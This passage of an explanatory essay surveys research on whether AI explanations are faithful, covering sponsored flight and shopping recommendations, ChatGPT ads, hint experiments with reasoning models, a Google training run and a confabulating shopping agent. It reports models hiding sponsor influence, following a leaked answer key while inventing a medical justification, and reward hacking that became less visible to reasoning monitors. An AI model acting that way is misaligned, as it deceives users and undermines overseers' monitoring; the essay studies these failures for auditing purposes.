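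Wealth again mattered far more than commission. With GPT-3.5, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the sponsored rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points.

Two estimates of $\alpha$ for GPT-3.5 seem to be on different scales, so the close match that Maier and colleagues report between their 0.81 and the original 0.86 is doubtful. Wu and colleagues list an $\alpha$ of 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which apparently never recommended the sponsored flight in that test. If $\alpha$ were the term in the formula, zero would mean a 50% chance of recommending it, so the original table probably gives plain probabilities. The replication's 0.81 converts to about 69%, well short of 86%.

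The replication is also useful for its mistakes. Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the experiments from the paper's description alone and made three errors that each moved a result by tens of percentage points:

- They allowed the judge model only 64 tokens (pieces of words) per verdict. A judge that reasons first used them all up and returned nothing, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% when they expected about 65%.
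- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, which no judge ever saw.
- The judge read the model's reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning repeated the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed. The rate of non-disclosure came out at 3%, when the original results suggested about 96%.

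In the third error, the sponsorship appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its message to the customer, so a user who saw only the reply would not have learned about it.

Even after these corrections, the findings on disclosure are less reliable than those on choice. Maier and colleagues had three models label the same 1,000 replies from the second experiment. Two OpenAI models labeled 33% and 34% of them as having an undisclosed sponsorship, but the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labeled only 5% that way. The models' labels matched much more closely on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight at all. Neither paper reports a human check of the disclosure labels, so the 65% and 72% figures depend heavily on what GPT-4o counted as disclosure.

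### Asking for a table first

Maier and colleagues also tested a short request that customers can add to their own messages. It asked the model to list all the flights in a neutral table before choosing the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53% to zero across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The paper's title credits the table, but the request also included a rule for choosing. A version that told the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without asking for a table, brought the open models' rate down to 2.4%, so most of the improvement may come from the rule. Asking the model to act as an independent travel advisor was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1%.

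This result concerns only the choice of product, since the researchers did not measure whether replies became more open about the sponsor. But the request also makes the explanation easier to check, because a user who has set the rule and can see the prices can check "this is the cheapest" against them. The method works less well for a hotel or a laptop, where the user may not know in advance what to prioritize, and it cannot help if the site leaves cheaper options off the list.

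### When the sponsor's influence comes earlier

An assistant can also give an accurate reason for a recommendation that a sponsor has influenced. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, split a simulated shopping assistant into two models. One asked the shopper a question, and the other, which did not know who the sponsor was, recommended a product based on the answer.

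In one example, an assistant asks a shopper whether comfort or battery life matters more in headphones. The two pairs under consideration have equal battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but the other is much better on a feature the assistant didn't ask about. A shopper who cares mostly about that feature might honestly answer "comfort" and get the sponsored pair. The explanation "I chose these because you said comfort matters more" would then be a faithful account of the last step, but it would leave out the sponsor's influence on the question.

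Li instructed the questioner to ask one-sided questions of this kind, and the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. A judge model rated all 20 recommendations sampled from this condition as consistent with the shopper's answers. When asked about the questions themselves, the same judge noticed that they were one-sided. Li also tried a milder instruction, telling the questioner that the platform benefits from one product but asking it to stay helpful. This had no effect. The study used invented products and shoppers, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't show that any store uses it.

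Ads can also reach an agent through its tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Of 101,363 open servers, only 579 showed signs of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads in the researchers' tests. Of the 6,499 ads they checked for disclosure, 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored, 5.5% included a reason for their selection, and 42.2% disclosed nothing about their commercial nature. Most of the ads whose source the researchers could trace were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission. The operator may have listed some of those products anyway, so an affiliate link does not prove that payment caused the recommendation.

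An agent may have no way to tell its user that an item is paid unless the tool marks it. Even then, the model receives the label only as text and can leave it out of the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues measured what servers sent to agents, but not what agents then told people. They propose that tools attach a standard note to each ad, naming the advertiser and the reason the ad was selected, and that the agent's software display this note regardless of what the model writes. They also cite earlier experiments in which agents were less likely to pick an item marked "Sponsored".

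### What ChatGPT tells users about its ads

The largest chatbots have so far used only labeled ads. Qiu and Mei (2026) write in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that they know of no publicly documented product that openly auctions space inside a chatbot's generated text. Wu and colleagues' figures therefore describe what models do under a sponsor's instruction, not how often people receive such advice.

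OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on February 9. The ads appear below the answer for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a test with 50,000 prompts in which ads accompanied 25% to 30% of commercial queries.

Each ad has a menu with an "About this ad" option. According to AdGuard's *ChatGPT ads hit the Web*, this option opens a pop-up that names the sponsor and gives a reason the user is seeing the ad. OpenAI's general descriptions of how it selects ads differ on what determines their order. Its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), says that if several advertisers qualify, the ad most relevant to the chat comes first. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that the ranking also depends on how much advertisers bid. The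 practice may have changed since the announcement in February, but a user who has read only the announcement would not know that money affects the order.

A short explanation could easily skip other steps in the selection process. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants, followed by an auction. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system also writes its own search queries and matches ads to them. Advertisers cannot see these queries, so researchers who bought ads, as Andreou and colleagues did on Facebook, would know their own settings but not the query that triggered the ad.

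ChatGPT is not a reliable source of information about its own ads, because by default it cannot see them. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter asked it why no ads were appearing. It answered that ads ran only on mobile devices and supplied a chart. An OpenAI spokesperson said the claim was untrue.

Researchers have audited ChatGPT's ads, but no published study seems to have tested whether the reasons under "About this ad" are accurate. Emma Lurie and three colleagues set up 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Pouryousef and colleagues, who know of no other audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, write that the audit also found that ChatGPT keeps ads separate from its answers.

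OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers also lacks an independent test. Free users can turn ads off if they accept lower usage limits, so an auditor could ask the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. A consistent difference would be evidence against the promise, but finding none would not prove it, because ads could have influenced both sets of answers equally.

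Finding the cause of a slant would be even harder. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that software can shift a model's word probabilities to match another model's exactly, as long as the first model could already produce the same words. An auditor who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether a brand preference comes from the model's training or from a commercial setting added later.

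## Experiments that plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it

An auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers may never learn what biased them, so researchers introduce an influence themselves. They add a hint that points to a wrong answer to an exam question and see whether the model follows it. If it does, they know at least one cause of the answer and can check whether the model's text mentions it.

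### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a procedure with four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint added, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hinted answer is always wrong.
3. The researcher keeps the question only if the model changed its answer, and changed it to C.
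4. For the questions that remain, the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

The result is an acknowledgment rate:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the text mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. When the hint is present, it keeps its answer on 65, moves to another answer on 5, and switches to the hinted answer on 30. Its reasoning mentions the professor in 12 of those 30 cases, so its acknowledgment rate is 40%. The 65 unchanged answers don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

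A low rate does not mean that a model often hides an influence. A second model that switched on only 5 questions and never mentioned the professor would have a rate of 0%, but it would have left only 5 switches unexplained, compared with 18 for the first model.

The test's third step can also miscount. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, some answers will change to C by chance. The professor didn't influence those answers, so leaving the professor out of the reasoning is accurate, but the test counts it as an omission.

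### The first studies

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority figure. Others began with solved examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Both kinds of hint influenced the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that the answers shifted significantly and the reasoning did not mention the cause.

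Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train "reasoning models" that write at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models had plenty of room to include it.

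Chen and colleagues also rewarded a model during training for exploiting hints. The model came to use the hints more, but it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Most of these tests use hints that point to a wrong answer, which may make the models look more open about hints than they usually are. In a study Young also describes, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's working, so the model has something to discuss. A "Recommended" label beside a flight that is already a good choice creates no such conflict, so an agent might follow the label without mentioning it.

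### Twelve open-weight models and two ways of counting

Young repeated Chen and colleagues' design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One of the six hints moved the wrong answer to position A without adding any text. It rarely changed an answer, so Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five hints produced 10,276 switches.

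Two automatic methods then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether it depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor said", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If it found none, a panel of three other models voted.

| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
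|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
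| All five hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree by 13 percentage points overall on the same texts, and by much more on some hints. The professor hint is the second least acknowledged according to Claude's verdicts, but the most acknowledged according to the phrase search and panel. Young concludes from Claude's verdicts that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the professor and the supposed earlier answer, but the phrase search and panel do not support that conclusion.

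Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as an acknowledgment. Suppose a model writes "the professor said C, but the formula gives B", continues for a page, and ends with C. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgment. A judge looking for reasoning that depends on the professor's answer might not, and a user who read it would be unsure why the model chose C.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion paper, adds a third figure for the same cases, 74.4% from the phrase search alone. The largest gap between methods for a single model was 30.6 points, for Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledged 98.9% of its switches by one method and 68.3% by the other. No person labeled a sample of the texts, so it is hard to say which method is more accurate. The panel could also easily have missed an acknowledgment near the end of a text, because it saw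 at most 4,000 characters of each, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the models' median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens.

The figure for the supposed earlier answer may also be low because some models changed their answers at random. Each hint had 5,976 runs, and moving the wrong answer to position A produced 186 switches, or about 3%. If random changes were about that common under every hint, up to 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were unrelated to the hint. Without them, Claude's figure would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. This is a rough upper estimate, because the new position may have swayed some models. The other rows would change much less, since those hints caused many more switches.

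Acknowledgment also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by Claude's count. Size explained little of this variation, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. As in the invented example, the acknowledgment rate alone can mislead. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, but hints changed its answer in only 22.4% of runs, compared with 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Multiplying how often each model switched by how often it then failed to acknowledge the hint shows that both followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 14% of hinted runs.

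DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the judges applied different criteria. A percentage from one of these studies therefore describes a model poorly. It is safer to conclude that models often follow hints without acknowledging them in their reasoning, even blatant ones such as an announcement that someone broke into the answer key.

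### The reasoning mentions the hint, but the answer does not

Many users read only a model's answer, not its reasoning. Young therefore searched the two texts separately for keywords related to each hint. On average, such keywords appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers.

| Model | Reasoning contains a keyword | Answer contains a keyword |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
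| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate of the 12 models when Claude judged their reasoning, but its answers almost never mentioned the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) sorts 10,506 cases from the same experiment by where the keywords appeared. They were in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. So when only one of the two texts contained the keywords, it was nearly always the reasoning.

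These figures probably exaggerate how often models give users a false explanation. The models had to select exactly one answer, and many of their final answers were just a letter. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. It then noted that the answer key listed C, decided to go along with it, and answered only "C". That answer omits the reason for the choice but doesn't give a false one. The experiment can't show how often the models would have mentioned the key if asked to explain their answers.

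The keyword search also favors longer text, because a reasoning text of several thousand tokens is far more likely than a one-letter answer to contain a keyword by accident. "Consistent" counted as an acknowledgment of the hint about an earlier answer, although a model might write "this is consistent with option B" about anything. The lists also included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". For the hint about an earlier answer, the search found an acknowledgment in at least 72% of the reasoning texts, about twice the share that Claude accepted. Keyword matching can evidently overcount, although Young calls it a conservative measure because it misses paraphrases.

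The cases in which the model did explain itself are more worrying. Young read more than 60 examples and found two ways the explanations went wrong. In the first, the model presented the hint as a legitimate source. For example, the prompt for one question about diabetes and urinary catheters included a claim that the correct answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key, and Step-3.5-Flash justified its choice as correct "according to the given information".

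In the second case, the model invented a reason. Given the same question, DeepSeek-R1 favored option B in its reasoning, because high blood sugar helps bacteria grow. But it answered D, the hinted option, and confidently argued that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in its reasoning. A user who read only the answer would have seen a plausible medical explanation and no sign that the model had followed a leaked answer key.

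DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models more open about hints overall, so a model can do well on average and still give answers like this. Young does not report how common either pattern was, except that answers giving only a letter were more common than both. Users would learn more from a count of invented reasons, on prompts that ask for an explanation, than from the 55.4% figure.

It is unclear why models leave the hint out. Young hypothesizes, but did not test, that training is responsible. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a model gains nothing by including its doubts and sources in that answer. In one text, GPT-OSS-120B planned not to state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion", which Young interprets as active concealment. The model did leave something out deliberately, but its stated motive sounds more like tidying up an answer than hiding a leaked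 answer key.

Being able to open an agent's reasoning can matter to a user, as in the replication of the sponsored-flight experiment. If the agent writes "this one is labeled Recommended, so I'll take it" in its reasoning but "I chose the most convenient flight" in its report, the traveler can learn about the label only from the reasoning.

Users, however, often can't see the model's full reasoning. Young tested only open-weight models and notes that Claude, GPT and Gemini process their reasoning to varying degrees before displaying it. A summary can leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions, and neither of Young's two studies measures how often this happens. A proper test would compare the full reasoning, the summary and the answer from the same run. If a company doesn't share the full reasoning, only that company can run the test.

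### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual interpretation of these results. They argue that a model's computation is spread across so many operations that any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete, but everything it includes may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

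They first reproduced the usual result with three small models on three sets of questions. In at least 80% of the switches, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then offered three kinds of evidence that such reasoning can still be faithful.

The first kind comes from other tests of faithfulness. One test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. By this test, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts counted as faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. Another test altered the model to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the texts that could be tested contained a step that affected the answer.

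The second kind of evidence comes from asking again. They ran each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ runs would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, the small model gemma-3-4b came close to 90% with 16 runs, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many omissions are due to compression, meaning that the model can mention the professor but does not always do so.

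This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the value the formula gives never falls as $k$ grows. If 100 runs switch and only 10 of them mention the professor, the chance of seeing at least one mention is 10% with one run and 84% with 16. A model that mentioned the hint at random would produce the same rising curve, so the rise cannot show that the other 90 explanations were merely compressed. A user normally gets one run, so in this example they would have a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

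Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would have made the curves rise for every hint. In the small models, the curves stayed almost flat when the hint was in the metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. But a curve also stays flat when the chance of a mention in each run is close to zero, so the difference between hints may mean only that models hardly ever mention some of them.

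The model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The chance of at least one false report grows with repeated runs. A judge that wrongly reported a mention in one run out of 20 would do so at least once in 16 runs about 56% of the time. The flat curves suggest that false reports were rare for some hints, but false reports could account for part of the rise for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava rechecked their first kind of evidence on texts without any words from the hint, and their findings held. They do not report the same check for the repeated runs.

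The third kind of evidence, causal mediation analysis, is the strongest. It separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. The hint may act on the answer directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same things with the hint present. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

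$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but give the model the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. Suppose the model gives answer C a probability of 10% when neither the question nor the reasoning is affected by the hint. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

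For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the professor. So the reasoning influenced the answer and was not just added after the model had settled on one. Among larger models, Llama-3.3-70B had a similar indirect effect, but Qwen-3-32B had a negative one with the metadata hint, meaning that the reasoning it wrote when given the hint made the hinted answer less likely. That reasoning cannot explain why the model followed the hint.

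*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this second situation as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. Its main example is a model whose answer changes to match a hint while its reasoning stays nearly the same. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that an unmentioned hint can also work through the reasoning, by leading the model to write a one-sided argument for C that then leads it to answer C.

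That distinction helps someone studying how the model works more than it helps the user. A reader of the one-sided argument can learn which considerations led to C without learning that the model looked for them because of a professor's opinion. Similarly, the reason given to the headphone shopper in the previous section was accurate, but the sponsor had influenced the question that produced it.

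Zaman and Srivastava agree that the hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and they do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. Their objection shows that reasoning can leave out the hint without being fabricated. But the omission can still do harm, because a user who knew that the model's answer came from a leaked answer key might well have rejected it.

### A training run at Google that acted on the reasoning itself

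A training run at Google shows how training models to write better reasoning can go wrong. A developer might try this if models often leave influences out of their reasoning. The training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and Google analyzed the run to estimate the effect on reward hacking. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

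*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was hacking less. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

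Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46 of them. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned at least once would have fallen from 89 to about 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but used fewer of the telltale terms.

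Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to the process scoring the model. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. However, Google describes the experiment as a small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

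The result fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model rewarded for using hints rarely mentioned them. At Google, training that acted on a model's reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less often but did not stop it from taking them.

Companies that show customers a model's reasoning have an incentive to train that reasoning directly, so that it stops mentioning things that look bad in a product, such as a leaked answer key or a plan to cheat. Google's run suggests that this would make the reasoning look better to users without improving the model's behavior.

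## What models say when asked why they did something

In November 2026, a shopping agent bought 72 eggs for a user whose shopping list had no eggs on it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports the case from a screenshot posted by the user, an investor named Matt Smith. The agent could report that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart, but when Smith demanded an explanation, it replied that it had no good answer and could find no note about why it chose four. It then guessed that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his list. When Smith pointed out that there was no such line, the agent withdrew the guess and wrote, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

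This anecdote is a clear example of an agent changing its explanation of its own behavior as soon as the user questioned it. It comes from one user, so it can't show how often agents do this, and nobody can check what happened without the photo and the agent's execution trace.

The agent's last explanation, that it acted "without any reason," had no more support than its guess. If the list had no line for eggs, the agent can't have misread that line, but it might have misread another one or repeated an earlier order. Something led it to put four cartons in the cart, and it fell back on "without any reason" only after Smith objected to its guess. Its first answer, that it didn't know, was the best one it gave.

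### What a model can draw on

A language model answers "why did you do that?" the way it answers any other question, by generating new text. It can use several kinds of information in its answer.

A model asked why it did something can draw on the conversation, which may still contain the user's request, the results of tool calls and the model's own written reasoning. Some agents also save notes between sessions, and Smith's agent apparently looked for such notes. A model can also use general knowledge of how such tasks go. People who buy the wrong groceries have often misread a list, so "I misread the list" is a sensible guess even if the model has no information about what happened.

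The model may also have some access to its own internal states. It computes large sets of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it reads or writes. Later computations in the same conversation can use these activations, so a trace of what drove a choice might still be available when the user asks about it. That trace is lost if the agent's software has since replaced the conversation with a summary.

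Another model with the same conversation, notes and general knowledge could explain an agent's choice as well as the agent can. Researchers therefore look for **privileged access**, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. This access would matter most when the cause of a choice was never written down. For example, if an agent bought a flight because it was first on the page, but its written reasoning never mentioned position, the agent could only guess at that cause without privileged access.

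People can also be wrong about why they did something. In a classic 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments on this. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes them, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up an explanation without intending to deceive. The experiments don't show that models confabulate for the same reasons as people, but they do show that a sincere and confident explanation can be wrong.

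### Carrying the one

To catch a model confabulating, a researcher needs to know how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers partly found this out by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and tracing which parts of its internal activity contributed to the answer.

The model used parallel pathways. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Combining these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, and then add the tens.

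Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, its explanation came from general knowledge of how people add, not from any access to its own computation.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artifact of the tools. The part it misses could in principle include a carrying step. But there is good evidence that the last-digit pathway is real. In a related prompt, the researchers replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, as it should.

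This is one example from a small, old model, and the false explanation was harmless because a user could check the sum by the school method and get 95.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

The best evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the paper with the example of GPT-5.2 and the swerving car. Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers, without looking inside the model.

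Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that he has heart disease, and explains why. An observer sees the description, the answer, and a description of a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age and cholesterol. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the model about the second patient and compare its answer with the predictions.

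They call the resulting score normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanations. If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

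The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would quit, and the rest were moral dilemmas. Five other models served as observers.

Explanations from all 18 models made observers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Depending on the model, the explanations corrected 11% to 36.5% of the observers' mistakes.

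Some of the remaining error comes from random variation between runs rather than from the explanations. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score only 77.8%. Observers given the model's explanations scored 35.6%, well below that limit.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the small Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Users can't tell which explanations are misleading. A rate of one in fifteen may be tolerable when a model recommends a film, but not when it makes a diagnosis.

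The subject affected scores more than most differences between models did. The average score was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where a model's stated principles did little to help predict what it would do next. On two of the medical and income tasks, the researchers also checked which details made misleading explanations more likely. For income predictions, changes in education and occupation did, but changes in sex, race or age did not. They infer that the models mostly had trouble putting relevant considerations into words and were not covering up social bias. This won't hold for every task. In Matton and colleagues' nurse example, gender drove GPT-3.5's choice, but the model never mentioned it.

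Mayne and colleagues argue that their test will also stay useful longer than tests with planted hints, because such hints affect newer models' answers less often, and researchers have nothing to measure when a hint has no effect. Their test instead changes relevant facts, which should change any model's answers. But their questions gave the models no obvious motive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to a chatbot with a sponsor.

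### Prediction without the mechanism

An explanation can pass this test without describing how the model works. In the addition example, someone told that Claude adds by carrying the one would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, and to every other sum it gets right, because the school method and Claude's method give the same results. The two methods would differ only in the mistakes they produce. If Claude's rough estimate for 42 + 37 were too high, it might answer 89 instead of 79. A user who believed the explanation wouldn't expect that error, since this sum has nothing to carry.

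General knowledge in an explanation can also help an observer predict a model's answers. An observer who reads "His age and high cholesterol make heart disease likely" can guess what the model would say about a younger patient with normal cholesterol, but any model familiar with medicine could have written that explanation. To measure how much general knowledge contributes to these predictions, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

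| Model family | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models explained their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. Part of the advantage could come from written reasoning that the other model never saw, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage too, and they don't reason before answering.

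However, outsiders' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same score. Most of what made these explanations useful was therefore available to a model that knew only the question and the answer.

Even the small advantage that remains could come from a model knowing its own habits, without observing its own computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. General knowledge can't explain this, because the weights were random. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring their choices as they made them.

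A travel agent could be right when it says "I usually put price first" but wrong when it says "price decided this booking", if it took the top result that time without comparing it with others. Knowing the agent's habits would still help the traveler predict its next booking, but would not help much in finding out what went wrong with this one.

### What would have changed the answer?

A user can also ask a model what would have led it to decide differently. The reply is called a self-generated counterfactual, and it is unusually easy to test. If a model says it would have rated a patient as low risk had their blood pressure been 110, a researcher can enter 110 in a new conversation and check whether the model gives that rating.

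Mayne also led an earlier study of such replies, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which had much less encouraging results. The researchers gave seven models three simple tasks, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. That task had only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could ask each model about all of them and map exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its own answer would change.

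With no further instructions, the models nearly always managed to alter a case so that their answer changed, succeeding 97% of the time on the income task. But the alterations were often enormous. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one it would value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That answer is correct, but a homeowner would learn almost nothing from it about what the model's estimate depends on.

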